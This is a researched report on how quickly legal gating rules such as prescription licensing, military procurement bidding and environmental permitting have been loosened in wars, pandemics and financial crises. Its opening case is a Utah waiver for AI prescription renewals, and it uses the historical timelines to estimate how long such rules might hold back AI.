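# How Fast Gating Rules Relax Under Crisis or Competitive Pressure

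## What gating rules are and how they can be loosened

U.S. federal law allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" (U.S. Code, *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, 2015). The states decide who gets a license. Dispensing without such an order is a crime. In one case on Justia, an online law library, a jury convicted two people of selling a drug without a prescription, and the court sentenced them to one year on each count.

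An AI system cannot get past this rule by being good at medicine. Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions, compared its system with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. The figure appears in the company's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The pharmacist's legal position would be the same if the figure were 100%. The chatbot can take a history, check for interactions and choose the right drug, but it must then wait for a licensed human, as would a system far better than any physician. Controlled substances such as opioids are also subject to a second rule, whose definition of a practitioner, given in another opinion on Justia, covers various professions,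 pharmacies, hospitals and any "other person" whom the law permits to handle the drugs.

A gating rule is a legal requirement, such as a license, approval, permit or bidding procedure, that someone must meet before starting an activity. It differs from a liability rule, which lets people act first and makes them pay for any harm afterwards. Governments have loosened gating rules quickly many times, mostly in wars and pandemics. How fast they did so is the best available evidence on how long such rules would hold back AI under similar pressure.

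That pressure could come from a fast takeoff or an AI race. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within months or a few years (forecasts of its length vary widely), so the takeoff could be over before an ordinary legal procedure finished. An AI race is a competition between states or companies in which each fears that delay will give a rival a lasting advantage, which gives officials a reason to skip the procedure.

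### Six routes through a gate

The most thorough way to loosen a gating rule is to pass a new statute. The legislature needs only the votes, and normally the signature of a president or governor, and does not have to prove anything. The process has no usual length. A court can strike down the statute only if it conflicts with the Constitution or, for a state law, with federal law, which makes a statute the hardest kind of loosening to undo. A bill has already been drafted for prescribing. The bill in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, would make AI count as a "practitioner licensed by law" if a state statute authorizes the system to prescribe the drug and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorized the system. The bill went to a House committee on January 7, 2025, the day it was introduced, and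 Congress Docket (2025), a bill-tracking site, recorded no action after that. AGORA lists an earlier version as defunct.

Where a legislature has already delegated power to an agency, the agency can change the rule itself, but only within the terms of the delegation, which may not cover the change needed. For example, the prescribing statute lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services exempt a drug from the prescription requirement by regulation when the requirement is "not necessary for the protection of the public health." An exemption would let everyone buy the drug without a prescription, but it would not make a chatbot a practitioner who can prescribe drugs.

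*Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the ordinary procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking. The regulating agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its legal authority and the substance of the proposal. After taking public comments, it issues a final rule, which generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. For a major rule, broadly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, the wait is 60 days, and Congress can reject the rule by joint resolution. The White House budget office reviews significant drafts during the process.

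Repealing a rule takes the same steps as making one. The agency must also give a reasoned explanation, and a court can set the repeal aside if the explanation is arbitrary or if the agency exceeded its authority or skipped a step. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because the administration had not adequately explained its decision.

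Estimates of how long rulemaking takes depend on the starting point. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) followed 16 rules from initiation to final text and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample was small and did not represent all agencies. Counting only from the first public notice, the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median at 401 days, with 46.3% of rulemakings done in under a year. The gap suggests that much of the delay comes before the first public notice, though the samples also differ. Extra steps add a lot of time. According to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, economically significant rules that began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks for views before it has a proposal, took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without one. One to four years is a fair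 range for planning.

An agency may skip the proposal and the comment period if it finds "good cause," meaning that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. GAO counted 116 major rules of this type between January 2013 and January 2025, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. Including a few similar expedited rules, agencies issued between three and ten a year before the pandemic, 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. Only 33% of the interim rules that responded to COVID-19 came with information on economic effects, compared with 93% of those issued before the emergency.

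The word "interim" can also mislead, since agencies never issued final versions of 64 of the 116 rules. Some of these omissions are harmless, because 30 of the 116 rules implemented a single short-lived pandemic loan program, but no one should count on an agency to revisit an interim rule. Courts can reject a finding of good cause and throw out the rule. Even so, in an April 2025 memorandum, the president directed agencies to use the good-cause exception to repeal certain regulations without comment where the law allows. Some matters, including military functions and public contracts, never needed the exception because Congress exempted them from notice and comment from the start. That exemption matters for any government that wants to buy AI for defense quickly.

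A waiver leaves the rule in place but lifts it for certain people or for a certain time, under an existing legal power. The official who holds that power decides whether to grant the waiver, and the statute sets what the applicant must show. Utah has such a power for AI. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets selected firms operate under relaxed rules, under supervision and for a limited time. A company submits a deployment and safety plan, and the office can then suspend specific requirements. Doctronic got its waiver this way, with signatures dated October 23 and 24, 2025. The office treats the company's application as a protected record, whereas notice and comment requires an agency to publish its proposal.

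Waivers can take days or months to grant, and they are fragile. Doctronic's ran for 12 months with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either the office or the company could end it at any time for any reason. It did not affect federal law or injured patients' right to sue. A court can cancel a waiver if the official exceeded the power the legislature granted, but a short waiver may expire before the court rules.

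An emergency declaration is a formal finding by an official that activates powers a legislature granted in advance. A president, governor or health secretary makes the declaration, often within a day, and has to show little more than that there is an emergency of the kind the statute describes. On January 31, 2020, the US health secretary declared a public health emergency over COVID-19. The declaration changed few rules by itself, but it supported other ways of loosening them. That April, the health department cited the emergency as its good cause for loosening Medicare and Medicaid rules without first seeking public comment. The emergency lasted until May 11, 2023.

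Judges seldom dispute that an emergency exists, but they do ask whether the statute covers what the official did. In 2022 the Biden administration announced that it would cancel about $430 billion of student debt under a law that lets the education secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency. The Supreme Court blocked the plan ten months later, ruling that the power to waive and modify did not extend that far. Legislatures can also write a small emergency exception into the gating rule itself, with no declaration needed. Drugs in Schedule II, a tightly controlled class, normally require a written prescription, but a federal law, *21 USC 829*, lets pharmacists act on a spoken one in emergencies that regulations define.

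Enforcement discretion is even faster. An agency announces that it will not penalize breaches of a rule that stays on the books. It can do this alone, usually without having to prove anything, and the announcement can take effect immediately. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah's waiver also includes enforcement discretion, since the state's licensing division promised to "forgo any enforcement action" over the renewals.

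Courts rarely overturn an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that such decisions are presumptively beyond judicial review, in a case that also involved the FDA, which had declined to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections. But the activity remains unlawful, and insurers, hospitals and investors know that a new administration can decide to enforce the rule, so it is risky to build a business on enforcement discretion.

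Finally, a government can keep the question the same but change who answers it. Usually a legislature makes this transfer, though sometimes an executive does, and nobody has to show that the activity is safe. The transfer can take as long as passing any statute, but later decisions can then be quick. In Utah, the state's AI office held the power to grant waivers. In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the program. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that the board is advisory.

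A dispute over how to classify a product can also change who decides whether to allow it. States regulate a prescribing chatbot if it is practicing medicine, and the FDA regulates it if it is a medical device. Doctronic's executives take the first view, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), while some experts think the system falls under the FDA's authority. The bluntest way to transfer a decision is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law and can remove 50 state gates at once. A court reviewing a transfer asks whether the body that made it had the authority to do so. If it did not, everything the new decision-maker approved is in doubt.

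These routes usually combine in a crisis. An official declares an emergency, one agency cites it to skip public comment, another announces that it will not enforce certain rules, and a statute ratifies all of this months later. The quicker routes tend to be the easiest for a successor to reverse.

### Four measures of speed

A gate can involve several different delays that the labels "fast" and "slow" don't distinguish, so each historical case below includes the same four measurements where the dates allow.

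Recognition lag is the time from an event until officials accept that a rule is hindering the response. Decision lag is the time from then until the legal act that loosens the rule. Implementation lag is the time from that act until the activity it permits happens at scale. Persistence is how long the rule stays loose after the crisis that prompted the change.

Decision lag is the easiest to measure because one end of it is a dated legal document. People therefore tend to quote it, but on its own it makes governments look quicker than they are. Recognition lag has no such document, so it has to be dated from testimony, memos or the first request for a waiver. Officials may know for weeks that a rule is a problem before anyone says so in public. With AI, there may be no single event to measure from. Utah had no crisis in 2024, but its legislature concluded that some existing rules might stand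 in the way of useful AI, and the prescription waiver followed about a year and a half later.

### Permission and use

After a legal act permits an activity, people still have to carry it out. They may lack equipment, staff or customers, fear lawsuits, or face another gating rule. The permission itself often comes with conditions that slow them down.

Doctronic's AI prescribing program in Utah opened to patients in January 2026, more than two months after the October 2025 signatures that made it legal. Under the design described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), company physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they reach a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works on its own. Physicians were still approving every renewal in April, and also in July, according to ABC News. From January through September, the program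 received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The legal change therefore came at least nine months before the AI could renew prescriptions without a physician's approval in practice.

Companies can also use a system before they have permission. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's consent, and the refills continued anyway. A government may loosen its rules further before companies make full use of what it already allows. In April 2026 Utah reassured its medical board that Doctronic's system could not start anyone on a new drug. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that on October 5 the state allowed another company's AI to start patients on acne drugs, with three stages of physician review.

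## United States procurement and production rules in the Second World War

Before 1940 the US Army and Navy could normally sign a contract only after advertising for bids and taking the lowest suitable one. Congress loosened that requirement in stages between 1938 and 1941 and restored it in 1948, and a declaration of emergency loosened it again in December 1950. Most of these changes came from a dated statute or order, so the delays are unusually easy to measure.

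### The peacetime rule and its cost in time

According to *Industrial Mobilization and Material Procurement*, a history of Navy purchasing, the Navy wrote complete specifications, advertised its needs, called for sealed bids by a given date and gave the contract to the lowest responsible bidder who met the specifications. The winner posted a bond, and if it defaulted, it owed the government any extra cost of buying elsewhere. Officials could not accept anything that differed from the specifications, even if it would have done the job. If the bids showed that the specifications were unclear or impracticable, officials had to revise them and call for bids again. These rules were meant to prevent favoritism, especially from political influence.

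The procedure worked between the wars, when the Navy bought little and could plan far enough ahead to leave time for advertising, though the Navy history calls it "slow moving, inelastic." In a large war the delay would have brought no benefit, because suppliers have little reason to underbid one another when the armed services, the merchant marine, the Allies and civilians all want the same goods. Companies could not quote a fixed price for large ships and aircraft because they could not carry the risk or finance the new yards and factories. If the Navy had kept to the peacetime rule, it could have completed a round of bidding without receiving a usable bid.

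Officials had already seen procurement rules relaxed in the First World War. *Acquisition in World War II* (Bokel and Clark) reports that the War Industries Board of 1917 had the authority to drop formal advertising, and that some firms started production without a contract. Competitive bidding continued for simpler goods. The Navy was still buying small submarine chasers this way in the summer of 1918, although it had negotiated directly with Ford for 100 escort vessels.

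After the First World War, critics complained that nobody had planned for wartime purchasing. Congress made such planning a duty of the assistant secretary of war in 1920, and the Army opened an industrial college in 1924 to train officers for it. By 1940 the military had been studying the problem for two decades, so the recognition lag was close to zero.

### Loosening before Pearl Harbor

Congress made the first exception to competitive bidding in June 1938, when it allowed "educational orders," small contracts through which manufacturers learned to make complex weapons. It had rejected the idea several times because it feared favoritism toward the chosen firms. As Germany annexed its neighbors, Congress expanded the program to about $50 million. In March 1940 another act let the government accept the three lowest bids on a contract instead of only the lowest, which brought more firms into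 military production.

Germany invaded France on May 10, 1940. On June 28 Congress let the Navy negotiate contracts for ships and aircraft, and on July 2, 53 days after the invasion, it passed an act giving the Army broader authority (U.S. Congress, 1940). The act let the secretary of war build plants and buy military supplies "with or without advertising," pay contractors up to 30% of the price in advance, and hire private manufacturers to run government-owned factories. It also suspended the statutory cost limits on individual construction projects until June 30, 1942.

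Congress kept some controls. It maintained its ban on "cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost" contracts, in which the contractor's profit grows with its spending, because they had produced large profits in the First World War. The Army could instead pay costs plus a fixed fee. Suppliers who won contracts without advertised bidding still had to follow the Walsh-Healey Act, a 1936 law on labor conditions in government supply contracts. Several of the new powers also had expiry dates.

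The same statute gave the president a new power to prohibit or restrict exports of munitions, machine tools and materials, with up to two years in prison for violators. *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a history of the wartime agencies, describes a law of May 31, 1941 that let the president allocate scarce materials among users. This settled any doubt about whether he could deny aluminum to manufacturers of civilian goods such as jukeboxes. The emergency therefore made it easier to sell to the Army but harder to produce goods for other buyers.

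These changes did not require agreement that the country was about to fight. On August 12, 1941, more than a year after the July act, the House voted by only 203 to 202 to keep drafted men in service beyond their first year. Opponents argued that the danger was no greater than it had been in 1940. Buying weapons faster was evidently easier to accept than keeping conscripts longer, perhaps because it burdened individual voters less.

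### From Pearl Harbor to compulsory negotiation

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. Eleven days later, the *First War Powers Act, 1941* let the president authorize any agency involved in the war effort to make and change contracts "without regard to the provisions of law" on contracting. The power came with three conditions and was to last until six months after the war, unless Congress or the president ended it sooner.

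Nine days later, *Executive Order 9001* (Roosevelt, 1941) gave the power to the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships. The order removed the main steps of the peacetime procedure but kept many of the surrounding requirements.

| Subject | What the order lifted | What it kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | Advertising and competitive bidding | No discrimination by race, creed, color or national origin; a warranty that the contractor had paid no outsider a commission for winning the work |
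| Financial security | Bid, payment and performance bonds; the 30% ceiling on advance payments | "Careful scrutiny" before any advance payment |
| Price and profit | Limits on changing a signed contract, even where the government got nothing in return | The ban on cost-plus-a-percentage contracts; existing profit limits; a 7% cap on fixed fees where no other limit applied |
| Labor | Nothing | The Walsh-Healey Act and three other labor laws, including the Davis-Bacon and Eight Hour laws |
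| Records | Nothing | Reports to the president at least every quarter, with secret contracts listed separately |

*Executive Order 9023* (Roosevelt, 1942) extended the same powers to six more bodies on January 14, 1942, 38 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. They included the Treasury, the Department of Agriculture and the committee that ran federal aeronautics research, as well as the Government Printing Office and the Panama Canal, which were less directly connected to the fighting.

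The decision lag was 11 days for the statute and 20 for the order that implemented it. These figures are accurate, but they make the government look faster than it was, because the Army and Navy had been negotiating contracts since the summer of 1940 and war planners had worked on the problem for much longer. The December law extended existing authority to more agencies and more kinds of change. The 53 days of 1940 are a better comparison for a government starting from nothing, though even they followed the experiment with educational orders.

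Negotiation remained optional until 1942, when Donald Nelson, head of the new War Production Board, made it compulsory. Time's *Competitive Bidding Out* reported that he had ordered the Army and all other procurement agencies to negotiate their contracts and put speed of delivery ahead of price. Within about two years, the Army had gone from being required to seek bids, to being allowed to negotiate instead, to being required to negotiate. The Navy history reports that genuine competitive bidding stops in wartime.

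Nelson's second motive was to bring in small firms that bidding tended to leave out. His order gave them priority for contracts for simple, standard articles. He also proposed giving prime contracts to "pools" of companies that would combine their facilities. In peacetime, an agreement among competitors to share work can lead to an antitrust case, but here the government was asking companies to make such agreements.

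### What happened to output

American factories made about 1,000 tanks between 1935 and 1940 and nearly 88,000 between 1940 and 1945, by Bokel and Clark's count. They also made more than 231,000 aircraft during the war. Shipyards delivered about 271 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, in 1942 and twice as many in 1943. The Navy bought about 82,000 landing craft, which it had not needed in the previous war.

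It is hard to say how much of this came from looser purchasing rules. Higher spending alone explains a lot, since the Navy spent about $100 billion in fiscal years 1941 to 1945, against roughly $3.5 billion in the First World War. The Liberty ship program also relied on decisions unrelated to bidding. The designers chose a less advanced engine that factories could make in quantity, and the yards welded hulls to save time and steel. Some of the shipyards and standard designs came from a merchant shipbuilding program that predated the war.

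Output was also climbing before the December 1941 law. Defense production was 26% higher in October 1941 than in August, according to *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, which warns against crediting the rise to the administrative reorganization of late August. It seems most likely that the old rules would have blocked the expansion, because companies could not bid on the biggest items, and that most of the work remained after the rules were removed.

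The implementation lag was far longer than the decision lag. According to the Navy history, getting the authority was one thing and adapting the department's organization, staff and procedures was "quite another." The Navy had to bring in businessmen, lawyers and scientists to handle the volume of work. The lag was roughly two and a half to three years, measured from the acts of June and July 1940 to the Liberty ship output of 1943, though many goods arrived in large quantities sooner. Part of the lag came from building aircraft plants and shipyards, which takes time even when contracts go through quickly.

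### Excess profits and renegotiation

Without competing bids, the government could not easily tell whether a price was fair. Contractors often could not tell either, because many had never made the product before. With experience, they found that it cost less to make than they had estimated. The House Naval Affairs Committee and a Senate committee under Harry Truman watched for price gouging. Bokel and Clark judge that the committees found some wrongdoing but that patriotism kept it limited.

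Fixed limits on profit had already worked poorly. Ring (2024) recounts in *Presidential Power over Defense Contracts* that a 1934 law capped profits on naval contracts at 10% but led to only about $7.5 million in assessments over six years and gave companies no reason to cut costs. In a 1942 case about shipbuilding contracts from the previous war, the Supreme Court offered no remedy and told the executive branch to ask Congress if it needed new laws against profiteering.

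On April 28, 1942, four months after Executive Order 9001, Congress passed a law that required contractors to renegotiate prices when officials found that they had made "excessive profits." The law also let the government withhold or recover the money. This replaced a check before the contract with a check after it, so a company could start work at once but could not be sure of keeping everything it earned.

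In *Administrative Machinery and Procedures for Renegotiation*, Boyd, a lieutenant colonel on the War Department's Price Adjustment Board, explains how the renegotiation system worked. Officials used summaries of tax returns to find companies with suspicious profits and sent them a letter asking for their accounts. Two analysts separately reviewed each reply. If the case went ahead, one department negotiated with the company on behalf of all the departments, looking at its war business for the whole year. Lower-level officials held most of the powers to settle, but the under secretary of war personally approved any settlement that the government imposed on an unwilling company.

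Renegotiation took longer to set up than the contracting freedom it was meant to check. The departments published a joint statement of principles only in March 1943, and the War Department's staff manual was not ready until that August. By September 1943 the department had about 1,800 people, including clerks, working on renegotiation. Congress and the president also had to extend the law repeatedly to other agencies buying war goods, adding the last in July 1943, and they made some extensions retroactive.

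Still, renegotiation worked reasonably well. Ring estimates that in its various forms up to 1979 it returned at least $11.8 billion to the Treasury, or about 1.2% of contract spending. That is a modest price for not having to wait for bids, although it counts only what officials identified and recovered.

### How the rules came back

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, agencies disagreed about whether the emergency power still applied, since it covered acts that would "facilitate the prosecution of the war." The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that some agencies kept granting relief to contractors while others refused, so a company's treatment depended on which department it had dealt with. Congress had to pass another law to resolve the pending claims.

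The U.S. Congress did not enact a lasting replacement until February 19, 1948. The *Armed Services Procurement Act of 1947* (1948) made advertising the rule again for military purchases, effective 90 days later, two years and nine months after the surrender. The act brought back sealed bids and public openings but listed 17 situations in which an agency could negotiate instead. Some were minor, such as purchases of up to $1,000. Others covered much of what a modern military buys, including research, secret equipment, and technical supplies that need a large initial investment. The first exception on the list was a national emergency declared by the president or Congress.

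For some of the exceptions, officials had to put their reasons in writing and send a copy to GAO, then called the General Accounting Office. They also had to report research contracts to Congress every six months. Truman (1949), by then president, wrote to the head of the Federal Works Agency to ask for reports on exceptions to competitive bidding in civilian purchasing, and noted that he already required similar reports from the military.

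The emergency exception was in use within three years. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and Truman declared a national emergency on December 16. Two days later he told Congress, in a letter published by the Truman Library (1950), that the declaration already allowed agencies to negotiate contracts. This had required a new statute in 1940, but in 1950 the president only had to sign a declaration, and nearly all the delay came in the six months before he decided to do so.

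Truman did not clearly have the power to change contracts after signing them. Some suppliers faced bankruptcy because their prices were fixed while their costs rose, and others needed a promise of compensation for dangerous work. Congress revived the 1941 contracting powers on January 12, 1951, 25 days after Truman asked. *Executive Order 10210* (Truman Library) put them into effect for the Departments of Defense and Commerce on February 2.

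The new order copied much of Roosevelt's, including the labor laws and the permission to skip bids and bonds. It raised the general cap on fixed fees from 7% to 10%, but it also gave the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, access to contractors' books. Agencies sparingly used their power to amend contracts without getting anything in return. Between February 1951 and January 1952 they approved 21 such amendments, worth $8.2 million.

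The Korean armistice came in July 1953, but Congress kept extending the powers until June 1958. Two months after they lapsed, *Public Law 85-804* (1958) replaced them with a narrower version. Agencies could still amend contracts without regard to other contract law when this would help national defense, but they could no longer use the power to avoid legally required bidding or to waive bonds. Any commitment above $50,000 needed approval from a senior official or a special board, and every agency had to report its use of the law to Congress each year.

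This law, too, formally applies only during a declared national emergency and for six months afterwards. But the Brennan Center's *Presidential Power* records that it has stayed in effect since 1958, because Congress exempted it when the old state of emergency ended in 1978. Presidents have extended it to 14 agencies, and its use has spread beyond war production. In 2014 Barack Obama used it to let the US foreign aid agency protect contractors in Africa from claims arising from exposure to Ebola.

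Renegotiation, the wartime check on profits, did not last as long. It ended in 1945, returned in a limited form in 1948 and became a full program again in 1951, but Congress let it expire in 1979. Ring reports that 42% of defense contract dollars now bypass competitive bidding, compared with 17% for civilian agencies. In 2022 a House committee asked TransDigm, a maker of aircraft parts, to refund $21 million in what it considered excess profits. The company had charged the government $7,495 for one part that cost $189 to make. TransDigm refused, as it was legally entitled to. Ring argues that Public Law 85-804 could authorize the government to cut such prices, but agencies have used it to help contractors, mostly by paying them more or covering their risks.

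## How fast legislatures pass major laws in a crisis

Congress passed the First War Powers Act 11 days after Pearl Harbor. Legislatures have acted about that fast in several other crises, and once in a single day, but they have also taken nearly two years. Fear explains part of the difference in speed. The rest seems to depend mostly on whether someone already has a draft bill and how much new law the bill has to contain.

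### Eight laws and their dates

The table shows how many days passed before each law was signed, counted first from the event that most directly prompted it and then from the day the emergency text reached the legislature.

| Law | Trigger | Text introduced | Passed | Signed | Days from trigger | Days from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act (US) | National bank holiday, March 6, 1933 | March 9 | Both chambers, March 9 | March 9, 1933 | 3 | 0 |
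| CARES Act (US) | National emergency over COVID-19, March 13, 2020 | March 19 | Senate March 25, House March 27 | March 27, 2020 | 14 | 8 |
| Coronavirus Act (UK) | WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic, March 11, 2020 | March 19 | Commons March 23, Lords March 25 | March 25, 2020 | 14 | 6 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (US bank rescue) | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, September 15, 2008 | September 20 (Treasury draft) | House rejects it September 29; Senate October 1, House October 3 | October 3, 2008 | 18 | 13 |
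| USA PATRIOT Act (US) | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | October 4 (first Senate bill) | House October 24, Senate October 25 | October 26, 2001 | 45 | 22 |
| LNG Acceleration Act (Germany) | Russia invades Ukraine, February 24, 2022 | May 10 | Bundestag May 19, Bundesrat May 20 | May 24, 2022 | 89 | 14 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Bankruptcy of Enron, December 2, 2001 | February 14, 2002 | House April 24, Senate July 15, final text July 25 | July 30, 2002 | 240 | 166 |
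| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, September 15, 2008 | December 2, 2009 | House December 11, Senate May 20, final text June 30 and July 15 | July 21, 2010 | 674 | 231 |

Official introduction dates can make Congress look slower than it was. The bank rescue and the CARES Act, the largest US relief law of the pandemic, both passed as amendments to older House bills on other subjects. In the Congressional Record's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), the first version of the rescue appears under a bill on tax relief for soldiers, volunteer firefighters and Peace Corps volunteers. Dating the rescue from the introduction of the older bills would wrongly suggest that Congress had worked on the financial crisis for a year before Lehman failed.

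The measured time also depends on which event is treated as the trigger. The Emergency Banking Act took 23 days instead of three if the count starts on February 14, 1933, when Michigan closed its banks. Sarbanes-Oxley, which tightened the rules for company accounts and auditors, took 240 days from the Enron bankruptcy but only 35 from June 25, 2002, when the telephone company WorldCom disclosed a huge accounting fraud. A Senate committee had approved a bill one week before the disclosure, so the Senate already had a bill to vote on.

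### How leaders save time

Drafting a bill before the crisis peaks probably saves more time than any parliamentary procedure. Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* reports that Treasury staff prepared the banking bill under Herbert Hoover, the outgoing president, and that many members of Congress had no chance to read it before voting. The House took less than two hours and the Senate less than seven, according to Financial History (2023), and Franklin Roosevelt signed the bill at 8:30 that evening. The British government based its Coronavirus Bill partly on an earlier draft for an influenza pandemic. In 2001 the US attorney general gave congressional leaders a draft bill eight days after the September 11 attacks.

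In the House of Representatives, leaders can then move to suspend the rules. Members debate for 40 minutes and cannot offer floor amendments, and the bill needs a two-thirds vote to pass. The PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance and investigative powers, passed this way by 357 to 66 (Voteview, *Key Vote 107th Congress*). If leaders lack two-thirds, they can ask the Rules Committee for a closed rule, which also bars amendments but needs only a simple majority. For the first vote on the bank rescue, the committee filed its rule at 12:02 a.m., and the House voted that same day (Congressional Record, *Providing for Consideration of Senate Amendment to H.R. 3997*, 2008). The rule also denied the minority a motion to recommit, normally its last chance to change a bill, according to a summary by House Rules Committee Republicans, *Providing for the consideration of the Senate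 amendment to H.R. 3997* (2008).

The Senate has no equivalent and relies on unanimous consent to set how long each senator will speak. If any senator refuses, leaders need 60 votes to end debate, which can take most of a week. The Congressional Record (2001) sets out such an agreement for the PATRIOT Act, with about five hours of debate, including an hour for Russ Feingold, who cast the only Senate vote against the bill. The two chambers also skipped a conference, the formal committee that reconciles their versions of a bill. Negotiators settled the differences informally, and the House put the result into a new bill. Patrick Leahy, who led the Senate's side, complained that the House had broken a promise to hold a conference, which he thought would have been both faster and better.

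A British government with a majority can pass bills quickly because it controls the timetable of the House of Commons. The Commons took the Coronavirus Bill through every stage in one day. In Germany, a government bill goes first to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, which normally has six weeks to comment. Ministers can avoid that wait by having the governing parties introduce the bill in the Bundestag, as they did with the LNG Acceleration Act.

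None of these devices guarantees enough votes to pass a bill. On September 29, 2008, the House rejected the bank rescue by 205 to 228, with elections five weeks away and the measure unpopular, as MPR News' *House rejects bailout plan* (2008) reported. Share prices were plunging before the presiding officer announced the result. The Dow Jones index fell 777.68 points that day, or 6.98%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). The Senate then added higher deposit insurance and a long list of tax breaks, and the House approved the new version by 263 to 171 on October 3. The defeat delayed House approval by only four days, but it took a market crash and billions of dollars in tax cuts to keep the delay that short.

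Senate Democrats twice blocked the motion to proceed on the CARES Act while they negotiated for changes. In the House, Representative Thomas Massie tried to force a recorded vote, and leaders had to call members back to Washington during the pandemic to make up a quorum. A crisis doesn't always create pressure to act quickly. After the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, Congress took a year to pass a counterterrorism law, a delay that Leahy contrasted with the six weeks it took in 2001.

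### What fast laws contain

One explanation for the speeds in the table is that fast laws spend money or give power to officials, while slow ones set detailed rules. The bank rescue fits this explanation well. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long and would have let it spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets, with no review by any court. Congress added oversight bodies, limits on executive pay and a release of the money in stages, but it left the main choices to the Treasury secretary. Eleven days after the signing, he announced that he would buy shares in banks instead. The 1933 act let examiners decide which banks could reopen, and let the Federal Reserve banks issue emergency currency in what *Financial History* calls virtually unlimited quantity. The CARES Act mostly provided money, about $2 trillion.

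Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley both took years to implement. Dodd-Frank reorganized the supervision of banks, derivatives and consumer lending, and it called for nearly 400 new rules. Five years later, agencies had still not finished about a third of them. Sarbanes-Oxley set up a new board to oversee auditors, but large companies were not required to have auditors check their internal financial controls until late 2004, more than two years after the law was signed.

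Laws passed quickly in a crisis can still be long and detailed. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Legislation* (2001) lists dozens of precise amendments in the PATRIOT Act, such as raising the number of judges who could issue foreign intelligence orders from 7 to 11, letting investigators get stored voicemail under the looser procedure for e-mail, and requiring banks to examine certain foreign accounts. The UK Coronavirus Act was more than 300 pages long. Much of the text of both laws already existed. The PATRIOT Act's money-laundering part, for instance, drew on a bill that the House had already passed separately.

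The better distinction between the two groups is whether officials can use the law at once. Delegation does not separate them either, since Dodd-Frank delegated a great deal. A law that lifts a restriction, or lets an existing agency spend or investigate, can be used from the day it takes effect, while a law that creates a new regime first needs an institution, definitions and the years of rulemaking described earlier. If so, a bill that removes an existing requirement should move faster than one that sets up a new license, including among AI bills in Congress. Eight hand-picked laws cannot prove this, but Germany's gas law tests it directly because it did almost nothing except loosen gating rules.

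### Germany's LNG Acceleration Act

Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas in 2021, and Germany had no terminal of its own to receive liquefied natural gas (LNG) from ships and warm it back into gas. Three days after the invasion of Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz told the Bundestag that the country would build two terminals. The recognition lag for the terminals was therefore very short, but the decision lag for the permitting rules was longer because the bill didn't start circulating among ministries until two months later.

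Germany's economics ministry e-mailed a draft of the LNG Acceleration Act to the other ministries at 8:41 p.m. on Friday, April 29, 2022, and gave them until Monday evening to object, with silence counting as consent (BMWK's *Ressortabstimmung LNG-Beschleunigungsgesetz* (2022)). The Bundestag sent the bill to committee on May 12, and nine committees voted on it on May 18 (Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Klimaschutz und Energie* (2022)). The full chamber passed it on May 19, and the Bundesrat agreed on May 20. It took effect on June 1.

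The main gate was the environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's combined effects on nature and people that authorities must consider before they approve it. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (2022), authorities had to drop the assessment for floating terminals and their pipelines wherever a faster permit could help to avert or manage a gas crisis. They still had to publish the draft permit for four days and explain the exemption to the European Commission. The act loosened much else:

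- The public had one week to inspect the plans and one more to object.
- Builders could start before they had filed a complete application, if the authority expected to approve it and the missing documents could not have been ready in time.
- Authorities could wait up to two years after the permit before deciding how a builder must make up for damage to nature.
- Public buyers could treat urgency as proven and, where only one company could deliver in time, ask that company alone for an offer.
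- Lawsuits did not halt construction, and a single court, the Federal Administrative Court, heard them in the first and last instance.

The substantive limits on pollution formally stayed in place. Germany's climate target also stayed in place in a sense, because terminals must stop handling fossil LNG by the end of 2043. The deadline in the ministry's April draft was 2040.

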